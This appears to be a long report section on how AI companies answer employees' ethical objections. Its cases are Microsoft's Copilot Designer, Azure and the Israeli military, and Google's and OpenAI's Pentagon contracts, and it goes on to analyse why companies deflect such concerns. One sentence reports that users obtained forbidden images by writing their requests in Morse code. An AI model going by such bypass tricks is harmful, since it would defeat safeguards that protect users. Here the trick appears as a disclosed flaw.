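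Checking whether a trick defeats a filter is the right response to someone who reports a trick. As a reply to Jones's wider objection, that the product should not be on the market in its current state, the finding about filters was technical reframing. In one of the examples he posted on an internal Microsoft forum on 14 February, he had typed only "car accident", and Copilot Designer had produced an image of a woman kneeling in front of a car in her underwear. He had not bypassed a filter to get that picture, so the finding could not settle his wider objection.

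The post drew more than 70,000 views. On 6 March Jones took the matter to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission. In his letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), he complained that the company was advertising the tool for "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device" while knowing about its faults. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool. When that failed, he had suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", but by his account the company did neither.

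Microsoft's reply to the engineer appears in O'Brien (2024), *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. The company said it appreciated his effort in testing its technology and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". He had already used those channels, including an email address for the Office of Responsible AI that, he told the board, reached five people and gave no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it.

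Within two days of the letters, Microsoft changed the product. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) lists prompts Microsoft had blocked, including "pro choice", which Jones had reported for producing alarming pictures. The tool also refused to draw teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, but it still produced images of violent car crashes. Windows Central quoted Microsoft as saying that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls.

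The engineer Shane Jones received first a modular disclaimer, then technical reframing and finally a partial direct answer. The last reply fixed particular prompts, but *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, records that Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. Jones kept his job, and a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had arranged meetings for him with responsible-AI staff. OpenAI also met him and later thanked him for reporting that people could get forbidden pictures by writing their requests in Morse code.

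Jones told the Associated Press he agreed that the core problem was in OpenAI's model. But he said that ChatGPT, which used the same model, already had safeguards that dealt with many of the faults he had found in Copilot Designer. This weakens Microsoft's first reply because, if he was right, the company could have fixed much of the problem in its own software in December, without waiting for OpenAI.

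### Microsoft employees and the Israeli military

Unlike Jones, who mostly acted alone, the Microsoft employees who objected to the Israeli military's use of Azure, the company's cloud service, were organised. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, a group called No Azure for Apartheid asked the company to stop providing services to Israel's military, among other demands. In April 2025 Microsoft fired two software engineers, Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal, after they interrupted executives who were speaking.

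Microsoft (2025) answered the concerns in a public statement on 15 May. It said it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further. After interviewing dozens of employees and checking documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct. The reviews did not cover what customers did with Microsoft software on their own servers or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which ran on other companies' services. The company said it could not see either.

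The statement contains two of the patterns. Employees had asked whether Microsoft should serve this military at all, and the company answered that, as far as it knew, the customer had not broken the rules. This is close to deferral to compliance, but the rules forbade using Microsoft's services to inflict harm, so the review could have found a breach that mattered to the objectors. The passage about visibility works like a modular disclaimer, since it leaves the customer responsible for whatever happens on those servers.

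Microsoft deserves some credit for stating the limits of its review, but those limits make the reassurance much weaker than it sounds, because finding "no evidence" means little about what the review did not cover. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid, called the statement contradictory, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft releases statement amidst Israel Gaza situation*. Fortune reported that Microsoft would not tell reporters whether it or the outside firm had consulted the Israeli military during the review.

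On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the report made "additional and precise allegations". Current and former employees occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. According to Globes' *Microsoft president*, Smith responded that the military's use of Azure "needs to be tested".

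In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. The ongoing review had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Investigators had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the customer's files, which Microsoft's privacy commitments barred them from opening.

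What Microsoft said in May about customers' own servers was true, but this storage was on Azure, and the records that revealed it were in the company's own files. Presumably at least some of them already existed in May. The first review may have missed them because the reviewers did not know what to look for. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and said that its reporting drew partly on people outside Microsoft who had information the company could not get itself. Still, in May the company could have distinguished more clearly between what it was unable to see and what it had not found.

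Microsoft's decision in September, reached through a policy review, directly addressed the objection about surveillance. Its standard terms already banned the mass surveillance of civilians, so in the review Microsoft considered nearly the same question the objectors had raised. The decision did much less to address the broader objection to serving Israel's military. Microsoft cut off some services to one unit, and Smith told staff that the decision would not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel.

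Smith also wrote that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and that like every company it decided what to offer its customers. An employee could quote this to a manager who defends a contract by saying it is legal.

### Google and the Pentagon

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter in protest and several resigned, and management first resisted, then decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google later published a set of AI principles, in which it promised that it would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025.

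A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful" uses of their models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. He spent about two months trying to stop Google from agreeing to the same terms, and describes the effort in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

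Turner set out his concern in an internal discussion channel on 26 February, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He wrote that the word "lawful" had at first felt comforting, but that lawful uses would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because surveillance laws "were not written with AI in mind". He was in effect objecting to deferral to compliance before anyone at Google could reply with it.

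Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that about 250 people signed within a day or two. Dean then joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Turner also took holiday to draft a 25-page proposal. By his summary, it would keep Google's AI out of systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. It would also bar governments from using the AI to sift bulk data for intelligence on people not already under investigation. Seven senior employees would review military contracts, and a yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose whether the company had overridden them.

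Turner's objection was easy to act on compared with most ethical objections. His draft let Google continue military work, including missile defence and logistics. It gave the cloud division, which sells these contracts, two of the seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. He had also shown the draft to experts in military and surveillance law.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They read his message but didn't reply. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. He then asked the senior pair to decide whether Hassabis should look at it again, and got no reply. Senior managers had meanwhile been telling him not to worry because the leadership would never sign an "all lawful use" deal, but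 Google signed one in late April.

Hassabis's instruction seemed a proper first step, since he chose two people who could judge the proposal, but nobody made sure that they did. The proposal went unanswered until Google signed the contract, which is a response that fits none of the three patterns. This is Turner's account, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

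On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems can "centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The Next Web reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who signed, said the main response to such concerns had been to encourage staff to trust the leadership to sign good contracts.

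Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. This clearly rejects the letter's demand, but pride is a weak reason for rejecting it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest the company had come to answering employees' concerns was an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly mention the agreement.

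The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One expert, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks a lawful government use. On this reading, the law is the only firm limit, and the Pentagon makes every decision within it. Engineers who later object to a particular use can expect to be told that it is legal and that the decision is the Pentagon's, and both replies would be correct under the contract.

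Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, thought Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings. Liguori joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electricity grid. She stopped working the day after the company announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

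Wang (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"), relays in Chinese the reply Google gave the BBC. A spokesperson said that Google follows a consistent process for reviewing and signing public-sector contracts, which includes keeping to its acceptable use policy and AI principles. The spokesperson also said that Google has channels where employees can raise concerns safely and that it forbids retaliation.

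This is the clearest deferral to compliance in these cases. Kirsch complained that the oversight lacked substance, and Google answered that it had a process. Liguori objected to the work itself, and Google's reply doesn't address whether that work is right. But Google probably has more to say about the matter than a spokesperson's few lines to a broadcaster.

Google's leaders have made a fuller case inside the company. According to Turner, Hassabis argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out, and that it should judge a project by whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". Employees can dispute these arguments, which therefore count as a direct answer to anyone who thinks Google should do no military work. They are a weaker answer to Turner,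 who accepted some military work but wanted binding limits on it. Turner also asked how Google could weigh benefits against harms without knowing what the Pentagon was using its models for.

Google can also point to its competitors. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 1 May announcement named eight companies with agreements covering classified networks. The treatment of Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that refused. Objections to military work do sometimes succeed at Google. Turner mentions that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

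In early May, DeepMind workers asked Google to recognise two unions, partly to end military use of its AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% had backed the bid in a vote of union members, not of all staff. Dean had left Google by early August, but no public information connects this to the Pentagon deal.

### OpenAI's second thoughts

OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal on Friday 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on X over the weekend. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026), the company argued that it had secured the same restrictions Anthropic wanted, but in a different way.

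Critics pointed out that the contract protected Americans' "private information", which did not obviously include location records, browsing histories or financial data that the government could buy from brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that buying such data and feeding it to an AI system is lawful and amounts in practice to mass surveillance. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have ruled this out.

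By Monday OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on new wording but had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change. The new wording prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, explicitly including the use of "commercially acquired" personal information. Altman said the Pentagon had also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further contract change before using OpenAI's services. He told employees the company should not have rushed the announcement and it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

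The new wording addresses much of the concern about domestic surveillance and goes further than the law. It offers less protection against surveillance that someone could describe as unintentional, and none for people outside the United States. It is hard to know how much employees influenced the change. Nolan reports dissent among OpenAI's staff and at least one senior resignation, but users were also running a "delete ChatGPT" campaign, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*.

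### What was different when a company gave way

In most of these disputes the company changed something, though usually much less than the objectors wanted.

| Dispute | What objectors wanted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | An end to the contract | Google did not renew it |
| Microsoft, Copilot Designer (2023–2024) | Withdrawal, or at least warnings and a higher age rating | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
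| Microsoft, Azure in Israel (2025) | An end to services for Israel's military | Microsoft disabled some services for one unit |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract (2026) | Firmer limits on surveillance and weapons | New wording on domestic surveillance |
| Google, Pentagon contract (2026) | Refusal, or binding limits | No reported change to the terms |

The number of objecting employees does not explain the outcomes. Jones got prompts blocked almost alone, while more than 600 people at Google, some of them very senior, could not get a binding clause. Press coverage doesn't explain the outcomes either, because journalists covered all five disputes, but it may have been necessary. Jones had been reporting problems for three months when Microsoft blocked the prompts, two days after his letters made the news.

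Specific evidence seems to have helped. Anyone could type "car accident" into Copilot Designer and look at the result, and *The Guardian* gave Microsoft a claim it could check against its own records. Critics of OpenAI's contract could point to a missing phrase. Turner could also point to contract language, but he feared future harms on classified networks. Neither he nor Google could expect to see those harms, so an engineer who waits for evidence of that kind of harm may never get any.

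A written rule that supported the objectors also helped. Microsoft's terms banned mass surveillance, so the company could act against a customer without admitting that its own policy was wrong. Google's employees could have used the 2018 pledge in the same way if the company had not removed it the year before.

Timing also affected the outcomes. Google could drop Maven by letting the contract expire, which is easier than breaking it. OpenAI reopened its deal within days, when the Pentagon had just fallen out with another supplier and presumably wanted to keep OpenAI. By the time Google signed, several competitors had accepted similar terms.

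Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven (not the journalist cited above), thinks staff have also lost bargaining power since 2018. She mentions layoffs, and says Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise. But the earlier protest was still having some effect in 2026. Turner quotes a March *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven, and that the court brief had added to their worries.

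The five disputes differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference decided the outcome. Money may matter more than any of these differences, but the companies did not disclose what each concession cost.

### Why public cases are a poor sample

Public cases can overstate how often companies deflect ethical concerns, because an engineer whose manager listens has little reason to go public. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company receives 1,000 concerns in a year, answers 900 directly and deflects the other 100 with one of the three patterns. If one in 300 of the answered concerns and one in ten of the deflected ones reach the press, the public hears about three answered concerns and ten deflected ones. About 77% of the public cases would then show deflection, although the company deflected only 10% of the concerns it received. The real rates are unknown.

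Other concerns never become public because the person risks too much by speaking. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she is not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared for their careers. Jones deleted his first open letter when his employer told him to, and few people would have heard of him if he had stopped there.

The companies are unusual too, because reporters are much less likely to contact a marketing consultancy about a loan campaign than to contact Google about a Pentagon contract. The focus on military work distorts the picture less, since military work also came up most often in the survey by Widder and colleagues.

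Companies also reply differently in public. The answers quoted here mostly come from spokespeople, a president and a chief executive, who were writing for reporters, customers and lawyers as well as for the person who objected. A manager in a meeting may be franker, or may give the matter less thought. Jones received very different replies in private and in public. A security desk sent him a few lines, while the company's public statement said that it had investigated his report, valued employee feedback and was contacting him.

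Cases that never become public may leave no usable record even inside the company. Jones knew of no system at Microsoft that tracked responsible-AI reports from filing to resolution. If he was right, Microsoft could not have said how many employees had raised similar concerns or what answers they got.

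## Why companies respond in these ways

Microsoft's security desk closed Shane Jones's case on the day he reported the problem. Someone there may have wanted to be rid of an awkward report, or may simply have followed a rule about which problems the desk handles. The few lines he received fit either explanation. A critic who suspects the worse one could argue as follows:

1. A response that changes the question leaves the concern unanswered.
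2. Technical reframing, deferral to compliance and modular disclaimers change the question.
3. Companies produce these responses regularly, not by accident.
4. Companies produce them because they protect launches and revenue.

Green (2021) similarly argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that technology companies fit ethics into their existing incentives and discuss how to build a product instead of whether to build it. They can then defuse criticism while largely carrying on as before.

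Changing the question leaves the original one unanswered unless somebody comes back to it. Running a fairness test first does no harm if the manager later decides whether to run the loan campaign. A concern can also go away without an answer, as it did when the researcher's project switched to face verification. Proof that a company avoided a question therefore doesn't establish that avoiding it hurt anyone.

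The three patterns, by definition, replace the question "is this right?" with "what is the score?", "is it allowed?" or "whose job is it?" A critic who says a real company did this has to show that its reply fits the label, which requires knowing what the engineer asked. In most interview studies, the engineer's memory is the only source for both the objection and the reply.

That leaves the claims about regularity and motive, which need evidence from inside companies.

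### What ethics staff run into

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff. Their employers ranged in size from about 6,000 people to hundreds of thousands. The researchers, one of whom worked at Google, had contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

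Interviewees mostly found product teams agreeable but lacked the authority to require changes before a launch. A former ethics worker whom the paper calls Morgan said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

Senior managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money for work such as relabelling a dataset. Ethics staff had good experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage, but teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then there may be time only for a quick test, whatever the concern.

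Ethical concerns also had to compete with "North Star" metrics, the few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users, that companies use to guide decisions. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by adding friction to it. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company kept pursuing engagement by default. When ethics staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

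James also had three bosses during his three-month internship because the company kept reorganising its teams. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Reorganisations badly disrupted the work of ethics staff because these staff relied on personal relationships instead of formal power. Reorganisations could also hurt an engineer who had raised an objection, if the manager who promised to look into it moved to another team.

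The last obstacle was personal risk. Dave had started his employer's AI ethics work, but left because he expected to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch and have to act as a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups felt more pressure to speak up and faced more risk when they did. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, the co-author of *Gender Shades*, whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

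Some replies that interviewees described resemble the three patterns. Some product teams treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to give all of it to the ethics staff, who didn't know the model as well. Siva, a director outside the ethics teams, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. He said ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". However, academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

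The same obstacles came up at different companies, so they are unlikely to be accidental. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm* and also reports organisational pressure to put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. But people whose job is to question products will meet more resistance than most, and their successes are hard to see from outside because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. The interviews support the claim that companies regularly put pressure on ethical concerns, but they don't show how often a concern gets a direct answer anyway.

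One small finding counts against deliberate deflection, since managers can't get rid of awkward questions by sending them to a responsible-AI team they don't know exists. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether their employer had such a team. Six replied, and only one had heard of one.

### Beliefs that make these replies seem reasonable

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, mostly "ethics owners", whose job includes overseeing ethics across a company. All were current or former employees of companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Three beliefs recurred in the interviews.

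*Technological solutionism* is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A management consultant told the researchers that AI causes no trouble if the data are good and the company has checked for fairness and corrected bias. A manager who believes this would take the contractor's objection to the debt model as a report of faulty data and sincerely think a fairness test would resolve it.

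*Meritocracy*, in this setting, is the belief that talented people have risen to the top and can handle any problem, including ethics. Engineers sometimes decided whether a possible harm was technically realistic, and could dismiss it if they thought it wasn't. It is sensible for engineers to judge what a system can do, but their technical skill gives them no special insight into how a lender will treat its customers.

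*Market fundamentalism* is the belief that markets reward the best products and set the limits of what a company can do. One executive worried that following ethical rules that didn't formally exist would put the company at a disadvantage. Some people also saw the duty to shareholders as an ethical duty, so a manager could launch a product despite ethical concerns and still have a clear conscience.

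Metcalf and colleagues see no reason to doubt that these people want to do good work. They compare the industry with NASA before the *Challenger* launch, where, in Diane Vaughan's account, engineers and managers followed rational procedures and gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. On this view, a company can deflect concerns for years without anyone deciding to. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers inferred the beliefs from how people talked about their work and did not observe anyone settling a dispute on the basis of them.

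### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term *decoupling* for a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a 2012 review by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguishes these two gaps.

Suppose a company requires a fairness review of every product. If teams skip the review or fill in the form after the launch, there is a gap between policy and practice. There can also be a gap between means and ends, where every team reviews its product carefully, as the policy requires, but the company's loan campaign still pushes just as many people into ruinous debt.

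Bromley and Powell think the gap between means and ends has become the more common and more consequential of the two. Outsiders now check whether organisations follow their own policies, so ignoring a policy is riskier than following one that achieves little. Where nobody can tell whether an activity works, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main goals. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely case of this gap because its results are hard to measure.

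An engineer may find this kind of gap more frustrating than plain neglect. A company that ignores its review policy can be embarrassed into following it, but one that has already reviewed the product thoroughly has nothing obvious left to correct, even if the review didn't cover what the engineer wanted to know.

The term "decoupling" describes a gap but not who wants it. Critics often call it "ethics washing", the use of ethics for show. Ali and colleagues find that too simple, because ethics staff did get some products changed. Their success, however, depended heavily on whom they knew and who happened to be in charge. At a few companies, a committee had to approve products that an early assessment classed as "sensitive". Such a committee could narrow the gap if it is willing to reject products.

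### Whether launches and revenue are the reason

Engineers often blame financial pressure. In Widder and colleagues' study of engineers' concerns, one interviewee recalled an employer that sold user data to advertisers when it was desperate for income. He said almost everyone will do something uncomfortable if the alternative is closing the business. A consultant described constant pressure to get along with clients because each project affects the next contract.

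A reply can protect a launch even if nobody gave it for that reason, because incentives can shape replies without anyone planning it. Ali and colleagues found that companies tended to judge people on launches and headline metrics. Of two equally sincere managers, one might send every objection for a quick test and launch on time, while the other considers each objection at length and launches late. If the company promotes the first, other managers will copy the quick test, though neither manager set out to protect revenue. This version of the critics' claim is easier to believe than the claim that companies have a deliberate policy of deflection, and it means that replacing a few cynical managers wouldn't change much.

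Revenue doesn't explain everything, however. Product teams often feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but Dave said his suggestions hadn't done so in practice. If he is right, those teams were resisting changes that had little downside. The virtual reality company turned down options that a well-known competitor already offered, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect sales.

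Non-profits deflect concerns too. The contractor who objected to a job-matching tool for the aid sector said that the project's goals were largely to keep refugees in the Middle East and out of Europe. Widder and colleagues cite this as an example of non-profits answering to donors instead of the people they serve. Protecting revenue is therefore too narrow an explanation for these responses, unless it includes satisfying funders.

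Companies can also have a financial reason to listen to engineers' concerns. One of Metcalf's interviewees said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A company that expects a scandal therefore has a reason to answer directly, at least when the concern might reach the newspapers.

### Other explanations

The simplest alternative to the critics' explanation is that companies have too few people and too little time to answer concerns well. A person with forty concerns to answer will answer some of them badly. But a staff shortage is a better excuse for a small start-up than for a large company, which chooses how many people to hire. By Jones's account, the responsible-AI address he used at Microsoft reached five people, and a company of that size could have afforded more.

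Authority can be unclear as well. Metcalf's interviewees struggled to say which department should handle ethics, since legal, policy, research, design, safety and corporate responsibility all had some claim to it. They also disagreed about which executive should be in charge. A department can therefore pass a concern to another in good faith, because any of them could plausibly be responsible for it.

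*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) offers a rival explanation based on knowledge. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can know everything that people in an economy collectively know, but that prices let those people coordinate anyway. Companies have rough substitutes for prices, such as budgets and performance targets, but Gogoll argues that they have nothing comparable for adding up the ethical effects of many small technical decisions.

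In Gogoll's main example, an invented insurer, five facts are spread across the company and nobody knows all of them. A data engineer knows that one step in the pricing software links customers' addresses to census data about their neighbourhoods, so that the risk score reflects race. The actuaries know that the score affects health and life insurance prices. The lawyers know that many places ban the use of race but have less clear rules on stand-ins for it. The marketing team knows that the company advertises fair pricing, and management knows that it wants to avoid such stand-ins.

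Even an engineer who knows the facts may see the census step only as a way to improve predictions, because engineers have many words for accuracy but few for discrimination against neighbourhoods. If the engineer does object, colleagues may trust an engineer's view of software but not of ethics. Gogoll then imagines three replies. One colleague reframes the objection as a technical problem and asks for a statistical test of the effect on different groups. Another defers to compliance by sending the matter to the legal department, which doesn't understand the census step and advises caution. A third gives a modular disclaimer, saying that the team only builds the model. All three could reply this way without a bad motive.

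Gogoll also puts numbers on the gap. Suppose a decision involves ten ethically relevant connections between how the software works and how people will use it. Somebody in the company is in a position to see six of them, people recognise three, and one affects the decision. The gap is the share that has no effect:

1 − 1/10 = 0.9

Training alone could bring a modest gain. If it helped people recognise all six visible connections, and the company still acted on a third of those they recognised, two would affect the decision and the gap would fall to 0.8. This differs from Gogoll's view that removing one obstacle while leaving the others in place brings no net improvement.

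The paper offers a theory but no new data, and the theory fits some cases better than others. It fits the garment-worker project, where perhaps only one engineer had watched the footage. It fits the debt model badly, because the assignment was to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt. The worker-tracking app is also a poor fit, since the manager understood the problem, agreed with the developer and still refused the fix. Knowledge gaps can also be deliberate. Green notes that executives can keep engineers from learning the full scope of a controversial project, which limits dissent.

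Managers may also honestly disagree with the engineer. A manager who believes the loans help people might order a fairness test just to avoid an argument, instead of stating the disagreement directly. The engineer may also be wrong. An engineer who thinks a model selects people for loan adverts, when a debt charity is using it to offer them advice, needs a correction rather than an ethics review. Interviews with objectors alone can't show how often engineers are mistaken, because people seldom volunteer for a study to describe a concern that turned out to be baseless.

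Finally, the psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people avoid blaming themselves for harm. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes how people obscure their part in harm by displacing responsibility onto somebody else or diffusing it across a group until no member feels much of it. *Moral Disengagement*, a short guide from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, illustrates displacement with a company that blames "silly environmental regulations" for forcing it to hide violations, and diffusion with "We all said OK".

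Managers can displace responsibility by saying "Legal approved it" or "the lender decides", and a review that passes through five departments can diffuse it. Technical reframing is closer to another mechanism in Bandura's *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002), minimising or distorting the harm. For example, a perfect fairness score can make a loan campaign look harmless. On this account, managers deflect concerns to protect their consciences, and they might do so even with no revenue at stake. But their words alone don't prove this motive, because sometimes the lender really does decide.

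### How to tell the explanations apart

The table gives, for each rival, an observation that would favour it over deliberate deflection.

| Rival explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little staff or time | With more of both, the company gives direct answers to objections about whole products, as well as fixing bugs faster |
| Scattered knowledge | The reply changes once the person deciding has all the facts in one document |
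| Unclear authority | Decisions begin to arrive once the company names one person who must make them |
| Honest disagreement | Managers give the same reasons in private as they give the engineer |
| Mistaken concern | The manager can point to the fact that the engineer got wrong |
| Displaced or diffused responsibility | Managers answer differently once they must sign the decision, and their earlier private messages show they believed it wasn't theirs to make |

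If the company were deflecting on purpose, extra staff would produce more tests but no more decisions. Nobody would read the document with all the facts, or the appointed decision-maker would start referring concerns to someone else. The clearest evidence would be a private message in which a manager admits that the fairness test won't settle the matter but will keep the engineer busy until the launch.

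Researchers could test whether money affects these responses by comparing a company's replies to the same objection when different amounts are at stake. For example, engineers might raise the objection about one product that is a month from launch and another that the company already plans to cancel. If the company answers directly only about the second product, revenue or the deadline probably explains the difference. But the comparison wouldn't show whether anyone deflected the concern knowingly.

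Researchers could also test Gogoll's theory by checking whether companies miss improvements that would help their users, as they should if scattered knowledge is the problem. For example, a job site's product owner may know that many users have taken time off to care for children, but not that the ranking software penalises career gaps. A company that only wanted to protect revenue would have good reason to find and fix a fault that drives users away.

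Most of these checks require internal messages or a company willing to change how it works, and that access is hard to get. Widder and colleagues report that many teams they approached for their card-game study were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, a company may save money by understaffing a team, which then deflects concerns because it is overworked.

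### Engineers who convert their own concerns

Even a full record of a company's replies would not show how engineers had reframed their concerns before raising them. When that researcher cited understaffing to steer his project away from face identification, a manager could agree without considering his worries about surveillance. Someone reading the file later might see a sensible decision about resources and no sign that management had avoided an ethical question.

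The aid-sector contractor tried a different conversion, recasting the concern that the organisation might be sending people to bad employers as a breach of its own rules. The contractor quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior managers and asked them either to spend more on understanding the problem or to "pump the brakes". Managers who defer to compliance similarly turn an ethical concern into a question about rules. The contractor, however, hoped the rules would force a decision, but received a warning about their career instead.

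Ethics staff also recast ethical concerns as product improvements. Kate, one of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, said she very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She learned their jargon and offered to help them make a better product. This probably gets more features fixed than lecturing would, but it makes some objections hard to express. Several interviewees in the same study mentioned a problem whose solution was to leave AI out of the feature entirely, which is awkward to present as a way to make the product better.

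The card-game study examined who feels free to object. Widder and colleagues use *licence to critique*, a phrase from research on companies' environmental standards, to mean the freedom to raise concerns beyond those a standard lists. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. She had no engineering background, and doubted her judgement when she disagreed with an engineer who had been at the company for 20 years. A participant at another company found it hard to speak up in large meetings where colleagues responded to each new technology with a stream of praise and emojis.

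People also chose which colleagues to raise concerns with. The woman without an engineering background discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group but talked about AI replacing workers only with colleagues she thought would be interested. During one game, a man said he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his teammates, although they built physical systems and often discussed safety.

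One team played the game with its manager and said it didn't need to hold back, but its members were employed to evaluate the ethics of the company's products, so raising objections was their job. Participants from other teams said they spoke more freely because no boss was listening.

This makes it hard to attribute a pattern to the company. If engineers raise only staffing problems, the company has not deflected a concern about surveillance, because nobody stated one. It may still have caused the silence, if engineers saw it dismiss earlier objections and concluded that speaking up was pointless. Or the engineers may have learned to talk this way at university or in a previous job, or may never have thought of the problem as ethical.

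Suppose 20 engineers have an ethical objection to their work. Ten say nothing. Six present it as a quality problem, and the company fixes all six problems. Four state the objection openly, and the company answers two directly and deflects the other two. Its record would look excellent, with eight direct answers to ten complaints, but only two of the 20 engineers got an answer to their actual objection. The company clearly deflected two of the others, but its share of the blame for the remaining 16 depends on why those engineers didn't state their objections openly, which only they could explain.

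## How often each response occurs

No published study appears to have counted how often companies answer engineers' ethical concerns about AI products directly, and how often they respond with technical reframing, deferral to compliance or a modular disclaimer.

The *prevalence* of a response is the share of all concerns raised in a defined population that receive it. Interviews with volunteers provide neither the total number of concerns raised nor the number that received the response. The paper reporting the 115-response survey of engineers' concerns warns against using it to estimate prevalence, and the 27 supply-chain interviews have the same limitation. The nearest available figures count papers, workers or auditors instead of concerns.

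### Papers that mention a problem

The broadest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies dating from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 of them, or at least three-quarters, mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development.

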